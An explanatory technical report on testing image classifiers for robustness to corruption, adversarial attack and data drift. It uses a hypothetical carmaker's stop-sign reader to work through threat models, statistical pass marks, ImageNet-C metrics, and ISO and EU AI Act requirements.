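# Robustness testing of image classifiers for security assurance: corrupted inputs, adversarial examples and data drift

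## What the three kinds of test measure

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and outputs one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign", "speed limit" or "give way". Carmakers use classifiers to read road signs, hospitals to analyse scans, and identity services to match faces. Robustness testing measures how often the labels are still correct when the pictures differ from the ones the developers trained on. Fog, blur or compression may have corrupted the picture. Someone may have altered it to get a wrong label, which makes it an adversarial example. Or the world or the cameras may have changed since training, which is called data drift.

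People use "robustness" for all of these properties and others. In computer vision alone, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, found researchers using it for plain accuracy on held-back images, accuracy on corrupted images and resistance to attack. To be testable, a robustness claim must state both which property should stay stable ("robustness of what") and which changes it should withstand ("robustness to what"), as the paper recommends.

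### What a classifier computes, and what its test score covers

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A greyscale picture $h$ pixels high and $w$ pixels wide is a list of $hw$ brightness values, which *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) scales to run from 0 to 1. A colour picture has three values per pixel, or $3hw$ in all. The network turns this list into one score per label, a last step called softmax rescales the scores so that they add up to 1, and the classifier outputs the label with the highest score. Suppose a photograph of a stop sign gets 0.93 for "stop sign" and 0.04 for "speed limit", so the classifier labels it correctly. If a change to the pixel values moves those scores to 0.48 and 0.50, the output becomes "speed limit", which is wrong even if a person can't tell the two photographs apart.

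Developers usually collect labelled images, shuffle them, train on most of them and hold the rest back for testing. Clean accuracy is the share of those held-back images that the classifier labels correctly:

$$P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x)=y\big)$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $f(x)$ the label the classifier outputs, and $D$ the distribution, meaning the source of images and labels and how often each kind occurs. Because of the shuffle, the training and test images come from the same $D$. The score is therefore a fair estimate of how the classifier will perform on further images from $D$, but very weak evidence of how it will perform on images from anywhere else.

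In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on a toy task, telling stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes elsewhere, because it had learned position rather than shape. The network could have classified every picture with the original layout by at least three rules: shape, position or the number of white pixels (moons are smaller). All three gave the same answers on those pictures, so testing on them could not show which rule the network had learned.

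The same thing happens outside toy cases. Geirhos and colleagues describe classifiers that recognise cows on grass but miss them on a beach, and a pneumonia detector that did well at several hospitals but poorly at new ones. The detector had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped its predictions because pneumonia is more common at some hospitals than others. A stop-sign classifier trained in one town could likewise have learned to look for a red patch on a grey pole at the right of the frame, and still have excellent clean accuracy. Holzinger and Colletti (2026) point out in *Drift Happens* that a model can also score well on held-back images from its training period and fail on later ones.

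### Three quantities, one stop sign

Testers therefore measure other things besides clean accuracy. Average accuracy over a set of corruptions is

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\Big]$$

Robust accuracy, the worst case over all changes within a budget $\varepsilon$, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\Big]$$

And data drift is a difference between two distributions, the one at validation and the one in use:

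$$P_{\text{val}}(X,Y)\neq P_{\text{use}}(X,Y)$$

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the corruption formula and ImageNet-C, a widely used set of corrupted test images. $C$ is a list of corruptions with a frequency for each. The tester draws a corruption $c$ from the list, applies it to an image and checks the classifier's label, then averages the results over corruptions and images. For example, a tester might make twenty degraded copies of a stop sign photograph by applying fog, snow, motion blur and compression at five strengths each. If the classifier labels 17 of the 20 correctly, the photograph contributes 0.85 to the average. The corruptions do not depend on the classifier, so every classifier is tested on the same twenty copies. The average also depends on the frequencies in $C$. If fog makes up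 a quarter of the test copies but covers the road only two days in a hundred, the average will not match the accuracy a driver gets.

In the formula for robust accuracy, $\delta$ is a change added to the image, $\|\delta\|$ is its size, and the bracketed term is 1 when the label is correct and 0 when it is wrong. Because the formula takes the minimum, the stop sign photograph scores 1 only if every allowed change leaves the label at "stop sign". If a single allowed change turns the label into "speed limit", the photograph scores 0, however many others keep the label. The same photograph can therefore score 0.85 under corruption and 0 under attack without contradiction.

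Hendrycks and Dietterich's version of the adversarial quantity puts the minimum outside the probability. Read literally, this means the attacker chooses one $\delta$ and adds it to all the images. Robust accuracy lets the attacker choose a new $\delta$ for each image, which can only help the attacker, so robust accuracy is never higher than their quantity. A successful attack shows that the classifier fails on an image, but an unsuccessful one doesn't show that the classifier is robust there, because no tester can try every change. Attacks therefore give an upper bound on robustness, as Carlini and Wagner put it, and a lower bound requires a proof.

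Both accuracies count correct labels, not merely stable ones. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that outputs "dog" for every input, which is useless even though no change to the image can change its label.

Drift is a different sort of quantity, because its formula contains no classifier at all. It is a fact about the images and labels, and one photograph cannot drift. What changes is the stream of photographs around it. Since $P(X,Y)=P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)$, the change can enter through the images or through the link from image to label, and Holzinger and Colletti distinguish three forms:

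- Covariate shift changes the images while the right label for any given image stays the same. The fleet gets new cameras, or winter comes, and the stop signs arrive with a different colour balance or with snow on them.
- Label shift changes how common each label is. The cars move from city streets to motorways, where stop signs are rare.
- Concept drift changes the right label for the same image. The operator decides that the stop sign on the folding arm of a school bus now needs its own label, and yesterday's correct output becomes an error.

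These kinds of drift often occur together. Drift may do no damage, since a classifier may handle images from the new cameras well. Testers can detect a change in the images without correct labels, but they need labels for at least some recent images to learn whether accuracy has fallen. Concept drift on its own leaves the images unchanged, so a monitor that compares only images will miss it.

Papers use these terms differently, so the formulas are a more reliable guide than the names. *From XAI to MLOps* (2024) uses "data drift" for any difference between the joint distributions, which is close to the usage here. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) limits the term to changes in $P(X)$ alone. *Online Drift Detection with Maximum Concept Discrepancy* (2024) calls the change in the joint distribution "concept drift".

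### How big is a change?

Robust accuracy is defined only once the tester specifies how to measure the size of $\delta$. Researchers mostly use three measures, called norms. L0 counts the pixels that changed. L2 is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L∞ is the largest change to any one value.

For example, a greyscale picture might have four pixels with the values (0.5, 0.3, 0.7, 0.4). One attacker brightens the first pixel by 0.4, giving (0.9, 0.3, 0.7, 0.4). Another moves every pixel up or down by 0.2, giving (0.7, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2).

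| Change | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel by 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Four pixels by 0.2 each | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The two changes are the same size under L2. An L0 budget of one pixel allows only the single bright pixel, and an L∞ budget of 0.25 allows only the faint change spread over all four pixels. A robust accuracy figure therefore cannot be interpreted without its norm and $\varepsilon$.

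The number given for a budget also depends on the brightness scale. Image files usually store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8 steps on that scale is 8/255, or about 0.031, on the scale from 0 to 1. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture by that amount gives an L2 distance of about 12, so budgets under different norms cannot be compared directly. For L0 on colour pictures, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values changed.

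All three norms approximate what a person would notice, and Carlini and Wagner say that none does so perfectly. Shifting the stop-sign photograph one pixel to the left makes no visible difference, but pixel values change sharply along the edge of the sign, so L∞ is large. A sticker on the sign is obvious, even though it leaves most of the picture unchanged.

### What the attacker can see

The more attackers know about a classifier, the better their chance of finding a change to an image that causes a misclassification, although the formula for robust accuracy has no term for this knowledge. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals but may be able to submit images and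 read the outputs, which may include the scores or only the final label. Gray-box attacks fall in between. For example, the attacker may know the architecture but not the trained values inside it.

For the stop sign, a white-box attacker can calculate which pixels to brighten or darken to raise the classifier's score for "speed limit". A black-box attacker has to probe the classifier with trial images, or build a substitute and attack that, since an altered photograph that fools the substitute often fools the real classifier too. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical ones, and says that analysts study the white-box case mainly to test systems against worst-case adversaries. White-box testing seems the right default for security work, because a model file can leak, and a result that depended on its secrecy is then worth much less.

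### Reliability and security

Reliability concerns failures that nobody intended. Security concerns failures that somebody causes. Dong and colleagues measure reliability as the probability that the classifier mislabels the next random input:

$$\lambda=\int_{x\in\mathcal{X}}\mathbf{1}\{x\text{ causes a misclassification}\}\;\mathrm{Op}(x)\,dx$$

$\mathrm{Op}(x)$ is the operational profile, which gives the probability of each input in actual use, so each possible error counts in proportion to how often it will occur. That weighting no longer holds when an attacker chooses the inputs. Suppose a certain pattern of specks makes the classifier label a stop sign "speed limit", and ordinary dirt forms that pattern on one sign in ten million. The error adds almost nothing to $\lambda$, and a reliability engineer could reasonably ignore it. But someone who knows the pattern can paint it on the sign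 at a chosen junction and cause the error nearly every time a car passes. The wrong label and the danger to the driver are the same in both cases. To assess reliability, the engineer needs to know how often the error will happen, whereas assessing security requires knowing whether anyone can cause it.

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, explain the distinction between unintended errors, which they call "safety", and deliberate attacks with the example of a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, lets the receiver detect accidental garbling. But an opponent can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match, so the sender needs an authentication code, which depends on a secret key, to protect against deliberate changes. Similarly, a good score on random corruptions is real evidence that a classifier can handle noise,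 but only weak evidence that it can withstand an opponent.

Intent distinguishes an adversarial example from a corrupted input, so the same blur is a corruption if it comes from a dirty lens and an attack if a fraudster adds it. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing webpages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images without using optimisation.

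The EU AI Act also separates the two. In the European Commission's *Article 15* text, paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, while paragraph 5 covers unauthorised people who exploit vulnerabilities, and names adversarial examples. Drift doesn't belong wholly to either category, because it can raise the rate of accidental errors and can also make old attack test results a poor guide to how the system handles current images.

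### From a number to an argument

Concluding from a test result that a system is acceptable requires an assurance argument, which consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and the reasoning that connects them. NIST's *assurance case* entry, which takes its wording from an international standard, also requires "explicit assumptions". With classifiers, these assumptions tend to be the weak part of the argument.

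Suppose a carmaker claims that its classifier labels at least 98% of stop signs correctly in daylight and in fog up to a stated density. The evidence is a test on photographs with simulated fog. The carmaker also has to show that simulated fog affects the classifier much as real fog does, perhaps with a smaller set of photographs from real foggy roads. These fog tests do not support a claim about people who tamper with signs. The carmaker needs a separate claim for that, which states the attacker's access and the allowed changes and is supported by attack tests or proofs. Both claims also assume that the cars' cameras still capture the kind of images the carmaker tested on. No test before release can show that this will remain true, so the carmaker has to check for drift for as long as the cars are on the road.

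## Setting the security claim and the pass marks before testing

No test can refute the claim that "the classifier is robust". If the classifier misreads a stop sign in fog, its maker can answer that the fog was unusually thick, or that "robust" only meant resistant to attackers. A refutable claim specifies which signs and conditions it covers, which changes the classifier should withstand, what will be measured, and what result would count as failure. The tester has to set the pass mark before testing, because someone who has already seen a score of 93% can easily justify a pass mark of 92%.

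Suppose a carmaker fits its cars with a front camera that sends a cropped picture of each road sign to a classifier with 43 labels, one for each type of sign it can identify. (The carmaker and its numbers are invented.) The carmaker can take much of the procedure from ISO/IEC 24029-3, a draft standard on assessing neural networks by statistical methods, dated 8 December 2025 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2025). ISO's members finished voting on the draft on 28 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's page *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3* (ISS). In June ISO still listed the draft as under development, so the details may change.

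### The operating domain

ISO describes a domain as a region of all the possible inputs, marked out by attributes with limits. For the sign reader, the attributes might be these:

| Attribute | Inside the operating domain | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | The 43 types, in the national design | Foreign, temporary or handwritten signs |
| Size in the picture | At least 32 pixels across | Smaller |
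| Light | Daylight, or night with headlights | Low sun shining into the lens |
| Weather | Dry, rain, or fog with at least 100 metres' visibility | Thicker fog, snow covering the sign |
| Camera | The model fitted at launch, with a clean or dusty lens | Other models, cracked or icy lenses |

A tester can check a photograph against every row, which "normal driving conditions" would not allow.

ISO then separates in-domain robustness, which covers rare or difficult conditions within these limits, from out-of-domain robustness, which covers conditions beyond them. Its example is a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany. Background noise and a poor microphone are in-domain problems, whereas Austrian German is out of domain. Testing the recogniser on Austrian speakers tells users in Austria what to expect, but doesn't mean that the developers designed it for them. A change in the proportions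 of familiar inputs also counts as out of domain, for example when developers validated the recogniser on equal numbers of men and women but 80% of its users are men.

A car crossing a border is the sign reader's equivalent of the Austrian German example. The classifier has no "none of these" label, so it will give every foreign sign one of its 43 labels. The carmaker may prefer the car to detect the unfamiliar sign and leave the decision to the driver. ISO allows for this kind of solution, and the test then measures how reliably the system detects such signs.

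The ISO draft puts adversarial robustness under the heading "In-domain robustness assessment". This helps because a carmaker then can't dismiss a doctored stop sign as outside the intended use. But the draft uses the term inconsistently. The same clause covers distribution shift, which the general clause treats as out-of-domain, and the clause on performance drops gives adversarial testing as an example of comparing in-domain with out-of-domain results. The carmaker would do better to write the conditions themselves into its claims than to rely on the labels "in-domain" and "out-of-domain".

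### Listing the disturbances

At inception, the earliest life-cycle stage in the draft, ISO recommends working from the top down. The developer splits the domain into parts such as weather, lighting and road conditions, and works out how each could affect the image. The developer then describes the type, variability and intensity of each disturbance and justifies the description. It should be specific enough to test, such as "fog with visibility from 1,000 down to 100 metres, simulated at five severities" rather than just "fog". During development and use, the developer also works from the bottom up, starting from failures in real data, which may reveal disturbances nobody had listed.

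Disturbances also occur together. ISO requires testers to measure each one separately whenever possible, and then to test meaningful combinations. Testing every combination would rarely be practical, because six disturbances at five severities need 30 tests individually and 375 in pairs. The carmaker might test rain with motion blur but leave out fog with hard shadows, which rarely occur together. Passing the separate tests doesn't guarantee a pass on the combination. Blur may hide a sign's outline and poor light may hide its colour, so a classifier that can recognise the sign from either cue may fail when it loses both.

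Whether the carmaker can attribute a failure to fog depends on the pictures it tests. ISO describes "minimal pairs", two pictures that differ only in the disturbance, such as the same stop sign with and without simulated fog. Photographs from real foggy days usually form a separate set, in which the roads and signs may also differ. They better represent what drivers will meet, but make it harder to tell what caused an error.

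The carmaker also has to specify the behaviour it wants. ISO uses "stability" for output that stays the same under a disturbance, but the classifier's label for a road sign also has to be correct. If fog hides the digits on a speed-limit sign so well that a person couldn't read them, the car should rely on something other than the classifier's guess.

### The threat model

Unlike fog, an attacker can adapt to the classifier, so the attack claim needs a threat model that states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The definitions of white-box and black-box attacks also come from this taxonomy.

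The stage matters because an attacker who reaches the training data can plant examples that make the classifier learn something false, which NIST calls poisoning. Testing a trained classifier on altered pictures is a poor way to detect poisoning, so the carmaker should cover it in a separate claim and limit this one to evasion, where an attacker alters the inputs to a finished classifier.

NIST's list of attacker goals includes making a system generally useless, causing particular wrong outputs and extracting private information. The carmaker is worried about wrong outputs, and has to decide which ones count as a successful attack. An attacker might need the classifier to label a stop sign "speed limit", or might be satisfied with any label other than "stop sign". Since the car may drive on in either case, the claim should count any wrong label as a success for the attacker.

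The carmaker should assume a white-box attacker, one with full knowledge of the classifier, because anyone can buy the car, take it apart and try to copy the classifier from its computer. It may still assume that the attacker cannot change the classifier, but only if other security measures prevent this.

The last thing to define is the attacker's capability, meaning which parts of the image they can change and by how much. The draft ISO clause on measuring adversarial robustness calls for a fixed maximum change but doesn't give a value.

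### Is the attacker with a small budget realistic?

Adversarial tests often give the attacker a small L∞ budget such as 8/255, which allows a faint change to every pixel value in the image. It is hard to think of anyone attacking a car who would have that much control and also need to keep the changes faint. To set exact pixel values, an attacker would have to intercept the image between the camera and the classifier, and someone with that access could probably replace the classifier's output directly. An attacker at the roadside can't control exact pixel values but doesn't need to be subtle, and can cover the road sign, turn it round or remove it. The attackers behind the phishing pages in NIST's example also relied on simple edits.

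This objection is weaker for some other systems. A person who uploads a photograph to an identity service controls every pixel of the file, so they can make precise changes. But they have little reason to keep those changes faint unless a human will also look at the photograph.

There are still good reasons to test the worst case. If the carmaker can prove that no change within a given budget fools the classifier, it no longer has to predict how skilled attackers will be or which method they will use for changes of that size. Such predictions also go out of date, because an attack that takes an expert a month becomes easy to repeat once someone publishes the code. Two laboratories can also run the same test with an L∞ budget much more easily than they can agree on what a typical vandal would do.

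A failure at 8/255 shows that the classifier relies on details that a driver would not notice, and any attacker who controls the pixels and has a larger perturbation budget can make the same change. Neither a failure nor a pass shows whether a sticker would work, because a sticker has to work despite changes in distance, angle and light, and it changes a small part of the picture by a large amount.

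Official definitions differ on whether an adversarial input must involve only a small change. Article 15 of the EU AI Act refers to "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", with no limit on the size of the change. The draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, *prEN 18282* (2026), from the European standards committees CEN and CENELEC, defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", but its definition of model evasion has no size limit. A carmaker that tested only faint changes would therefore test only part of what the Act covers.

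The objection seems right about cars, but worst-case testing is still worth doing. The carmaker can base it on a realistic attacker by fixing how much of the sign a sticker may cover and then looking for the most damaging sticker of that size. It can also keep a test with the L∞ budget, mainly because that test is repeatable and can give an early warning.

### Choosing metrics and pass marks

A single average over all 43 signs would be a poor metric. If the signs are equally common in the test, each makes up 2.3% of it, so a classifier that gets every stop sign wrong can still score 97.7%. The carmaker needs separate pass marks for at least the signs where errors are most dangerous. ISO requires testers to judge each part of the domain against its own threshold, and to justify how they divide the data, so that the division doesn't skew the result.

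One method in the draft measures the drop in performance from expected to unexpected conditions and counts the system as robust if the drop is below a threshold. Used alone, this method can favour a bad classifier. A classifier whose accuracy falls from 70% in clear weather to 69% in fog drops only one point, while one that falls from 99.5% to 96.5% drops three but is far safer. A sensible claim limits the drop and sets a minimum accuracy. ISO also allows pass marks for the share of test cases that fail and for the estimated probability of a failure. It warns against using measures based on data separability or on the curvature of the network's output as absolute assessments, because they are useful only for comparing models.

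The pass mark also has to allow for luck in the sample. Suppose the carmaker wants at least 98% accuracy on stop signs in fog and tests 1,000 of them. A classifier with a true accuracy of 97.5% would still get 980 or more right almost one time in five. To be 95% confident that the true accuracy is at least 98%, the carmaker can accept no more than 12 errors, because a classifier at exactly 98% would do that well only about 4% of the time:

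$$P(X\le 12)\approx 0.04,\qquad X\sim\text{Binomial}(1000,\,0.02)$$

The smallest test that could give the same confidence has no errors at all and a sample of

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.98}\approx 148.3,$$

or 149 signs. For 43 types of sign in five kinds of weather, that comes to 32,035 pictures. They should also show different physical signs, because thirty frames of one sign from a passing car contain little more information than one frame. ISO's clauses on thresholds compare the measured result directly with the threshold, so the carmaker has to add this statistical margin itself.

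The carmaker also has to justify the 98%. ISO says the threshold should reflect the task, the domain, the particular use and existing good practice, but for a car the best starting point is the harm an error could cause. Suppose the carmaker allows the whole car to miss at most one stop sign in 500 in fog, and the car's digital map catches nine out of ten signs that the classifier misses. The classifier can then miss one in 50, which gives a pass mark of 98%. This calculation fails if the map and the classifier tend to be wrong in the same places, for example at newly built junctions.

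If the developer sets no threshold at inception, ISO lets it set one during development, taking a baseline performance evaluation into account. This is practical, but a threshold based only on the baseline reflects what the classifier can already do, which may be well short of what drivers need.

The calculation from harm works less well for attacks. Suppose robust accuracy on stop signs is 90% and the map again catches nine errors out of ten. An attacker who must use one particular junction, chosen at random, then has a 1% chance of success. But attackers can usually choose. If this one can consider 50 junctions, and success at each is independent of the others, the chance that at least one of them will work is

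$$1-0.99^{50}\approx 0.39.$$

A white-box attacker can test stickers against a copy of the classifier at home, so looking for a vulnerable sign takes little effort. The 90% figure can support a claim about a typical stop sign, but not the claim that no stop sign in the city is vulnerable.

### Keeping the pass marks after release

The draft divides a system's life into seven stages: inception, design and development, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, re-evaluation, and retirement. The thresholds from the early stages still apply in the later ones.

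At deployment, the carmaker may convert the classifier to less precise arithmetic so that it runs on the car's chip. The conversion can change the labels of inputs near a decision boundary, so ISO recommends checking that the converted version still meets the thresholds. After release, the carmaker must regularly collect pictures that represent actual use and test the classifier on them against the same thresholds, more often where the risk is higher. If the classifier continues to learn, ISO requires tests on both the old and the new data. These would show, for example, if it had learned to read snowy signs but become worse at reading clean ones. A re-evaluation repeats the original validation and documents how the classifier and its domain have changed. ISO also recommends a final assessment at retirement to help whoever designs the replacement.

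### Three claims for the traffic-sign classifier

After making these choices, the carmaker can write one claim for each kind of failure. All three claims concern stop signs, and it would write similar ones for the other 42 types of sign.

- Corruption: within the operating domain, the classifier labels at least 98% of stop signs correctly in fog at 100 metres' visibility, and likewise in rain with motion blur. In neither case is its accuracy more than two percentage points below its accuracy in clear weather. The carmaker tests 1,000 different signs in each condition and accepts at most 12 errors in each.
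- Attack: for at least 90% of stop signs drawn at random from the operating domain, an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier cannot change the label by covering up to 5% of the sign's face. The same holds, as a separate test, for changes of up to 8/255 to every value in the picture.
- Drift: for as long as the cars are in use, the classifier labels at least 98% of the stop signs they encounter correctly. Each month, the carmaker checks 1,000 pictures of different stop signs, drawn at random from the fleet. If it finds more than 28 errors, it restricts the function within seven days and investigates.

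The 5% budget needs its own justification. The carmaker could ask road inspectors how large a sticker usually has to be before someone removes it. It also has to define when an attack counts as successful if several cars pass the sign from different angles, since a sticker that works on one car in ten is a different threat from one that works on them all.

The corruption and drift claims use the same 98% but allow different numbers of errors, because the carmaker has to show that the classifier is good enough before release and notice if it gets worse afterwards. With a limit of 12 errors, a classifier with a true accuracy of 98.5% would set off the alarm in nearly three months out of four. With a limit of 28, a classifier at exactly 98% sets it off in about 3% of months, and one that has fallen to 96% sets it off within a month about 97% of the time. Smaller falls can take much longer to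 detect, and the carmaker should decide in advance whether it can accept that delay.

### What EU law adds

The AI Act contains no such numbers. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. According to the European Commission's text of the article, the instructions for use must include the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, but the article does not require the same for robustness. Backup and fail-safe plans can contribute to robustness, so the carmaker's map could count. If a system continues to learn, its developers must also deal with feedback loops, in which outputs influence later inputs. Nolte and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that these loops can cause the data to shift.

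These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the supporting standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) to high-risk systems in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the new dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that one lawfully marketed unit is enough to cover later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same.

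The AI Act's requirements reach the sign reader through the rules for vehicles, not directly through Article 15, because cars fall under Section B of Annex I. The carmaker's description of the sign reader's purpose also matters, because under the 2026 regulation a system counts as a safety component if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, but not if it only assists the user or adds convenience. A sign reader that can trigger the brakes would probably qualify, but one that only displays the speed limit might not.

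The AI Act presumes that a system meets a requirement if it conforms to the matching harmonised standard, a European standard that the EU has published in its Official Journal for that purpose. The standards requested by the European Commission include separate specifications for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, according to its *General FAQ*. But only a standard on quality management had appeared by 21 October 2026, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

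The draft prEN 18282 supports Article 15(5), the paragraph on attacks. CEN and CENELEC submitted it for public enquiry in May 2026, and its scope includes objective criteria for judging whether a security measure works. Its contents list has headings for attacker knowledge assumptions, test design, red-team testing and acceptance criteria, so it covers many of the same topics as the carmaker's threat model and pass marks. According to the introduction, no set of measures can remove every risk, and providers may replace a technique that is not reasonably attainable with another if they justify this in the technical documentation.

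Consultation on the draft ended on 15 July in Germany, according to the German standards institute DIN (2026), and was due to end on 30 July in Denmark, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026). The standard was still a draft in October. It may change little before publication, because CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional procedure for AI standards. Under this procedure, a draft with a favourable enquiry result can skip the formal vote, and comments are held over for the next version.

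A carmaker that wants a finished security standard now can use ETSI EN 304 223, from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* describes it as a baseline of 13 principles that covers systems based on deep neural networks, from secure design to secure end of life. It is not one of the AI Act's harmonised standards, so following it does not give a carmaker the Act's legal presumption of conformity.

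## Testing with corrupted images

To test its corruption claim, the carmaker needs many degraded pictures of stop signs and a way to score the classifier's errors on them. Most researchers follow the procedure that Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019 with ImageNet-C. Their pictures come from ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels such as "toucan" and "pelican", so a score on them is little evidence about road signs. But the carmaker can apply the same procedure to stop signs and avoid several problems that researchers have found since.

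### The ImageNet-C procedure

The tester takes a trained classifier and measures its error rate on ImageNet's 50,000 unaltered validation images. A program then applies 15 types of corruption to every image:

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the graininess of light itself), impulse noise (as from bit errors) |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
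| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each type of corruption comes in five severities, which makes 75 versions of every image and 3.75 million images in all. Where possible, the program varies the corruption from image to image, for example by drawing a new fog cloud each time. The tester runs the classifier on all the images and records 75 error rates, one for each type at each severity.

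Developers should not train the classifier on the 15 test corruptions, because Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to measure how well classifiers handle unfamiliar corruptions, as people do when they see a new Instagram filter. They allow training with other distortions, and supply four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter on the lens and changes in colour saturation) so that developers can check their progress without using the test itself.

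### From 75 error rates to one score

Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for instance, usually hides more of an object than a change in brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a classifier's errors by those of a baseline, the 2012 network AlexNet. If $E^f_{s,c}$ is the error rate of classifier $f$ on corruption type $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

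The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 types:

$$\mathrm{mCE}^f=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}^f_c$$

The relative corruption error counts only the errors that the corruption adds to the clean error rate:

$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}$$

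Its average over the 15 types is the relative mCE. All these scores usually appear as percentages, and lower is better.

Suppose a new classifier and the baseline have the following error rates in fog. (The numbers are made up.)

| Error rate (%) | Clean | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean in fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classifier | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 60 |
| Baseline | 45 | 65 | 75 | 80 | 88 | 92 | 80 |

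The corruption error is 300/400, or 75%. The relative corruption error is (300 − 100)/(400 − 225), or about 114%. The new classifier makes fewer errors at every severity, but fog adds 40 percentage points to its error rate and only 35 to the baseline's.

A network's mCE measures its errors relative to AlexNet's, so it is not itself an error rate. ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015, has a clean error rate of 23.9% and an mCE of 76.7%, which means that its errors on corrupted images average 76.7% of AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich also give AlexNet's error rate for each corruption type, so readers can convert the ratios back to error rates. ResNet-50 gets about 61% of the corrupted images wrong, and AlexNet about 79%.

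Reversing the division also changes which corruptions look worst. Measured by corruption error, ResNet-50 does worst on frosted glass (89%) and elastic stretching (85%). But its plain error rate is highest on impulse noise, at about 77%, and is about 55% on elastic stretching, which is below its average. Stretching has a high corruption error in the published table because AlexNet makes relatively few errors on it. The carmaker's pass marks concern the share of signs that the classifier labels correctly, so it should use plain error rates and keep the mCE for comparisons with published models.

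### Accuracy and robustness

Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, the clean error rate fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and the mCE from 100% to 76.7%, but the relative mCE rose from 100% to 105%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness to corruption had barely changed. The newer networks made fewer errors on corrupted images mainly because they made fewer errors on all images. Some larger networks of the time did better. ResNeXt-101, for example, had a relative mCE of 80.1%.

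Cleaning up images before classifying them did not always help. When Hendrycks and Dietterich put a noise-removing filter in front of ResNet-50, its mCE rose to 82.1%, probably because the filter also erased fine detail from images that had no noise. A developer who had tested the filter only on noisy images would have missed this.

Like other measures of the drop in accuracy, the relative score can favour the less accurate of two classifiers. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 40 classifiers on images with gradually stronger changes of weather and style. A version of CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from captioned web images, fell from 87% accuracy with no change to 82% with the strongest change. A large ConvNeXt V2 model fell from 94% to 84%. CLIP's relative score is much better (23% against 55%), but ConvNeXt V2 was more accurate at every strength.

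### ImageNet-P and changing labels

A car's camera takes many pictures of the same sign, and the label may change from one to the next. Hendrycks and Dietterich's second benchmark, ImageNet-P, tests for this with sequences of slightly different images, using ten kinds of change such as tilting, sliding and rescaling. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames, the flip probability is

$$\mathrm{FP}=\frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big\{f(x^{(i)}_j)\neq f(x^{(i)}_{j-1})\big\}$$

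where $x^{(i)}_j$ is frame $j$ of sequence $i$. In the noise sequences, successive frames are unrelated, so the tester compares each frame with the clean first one instead.

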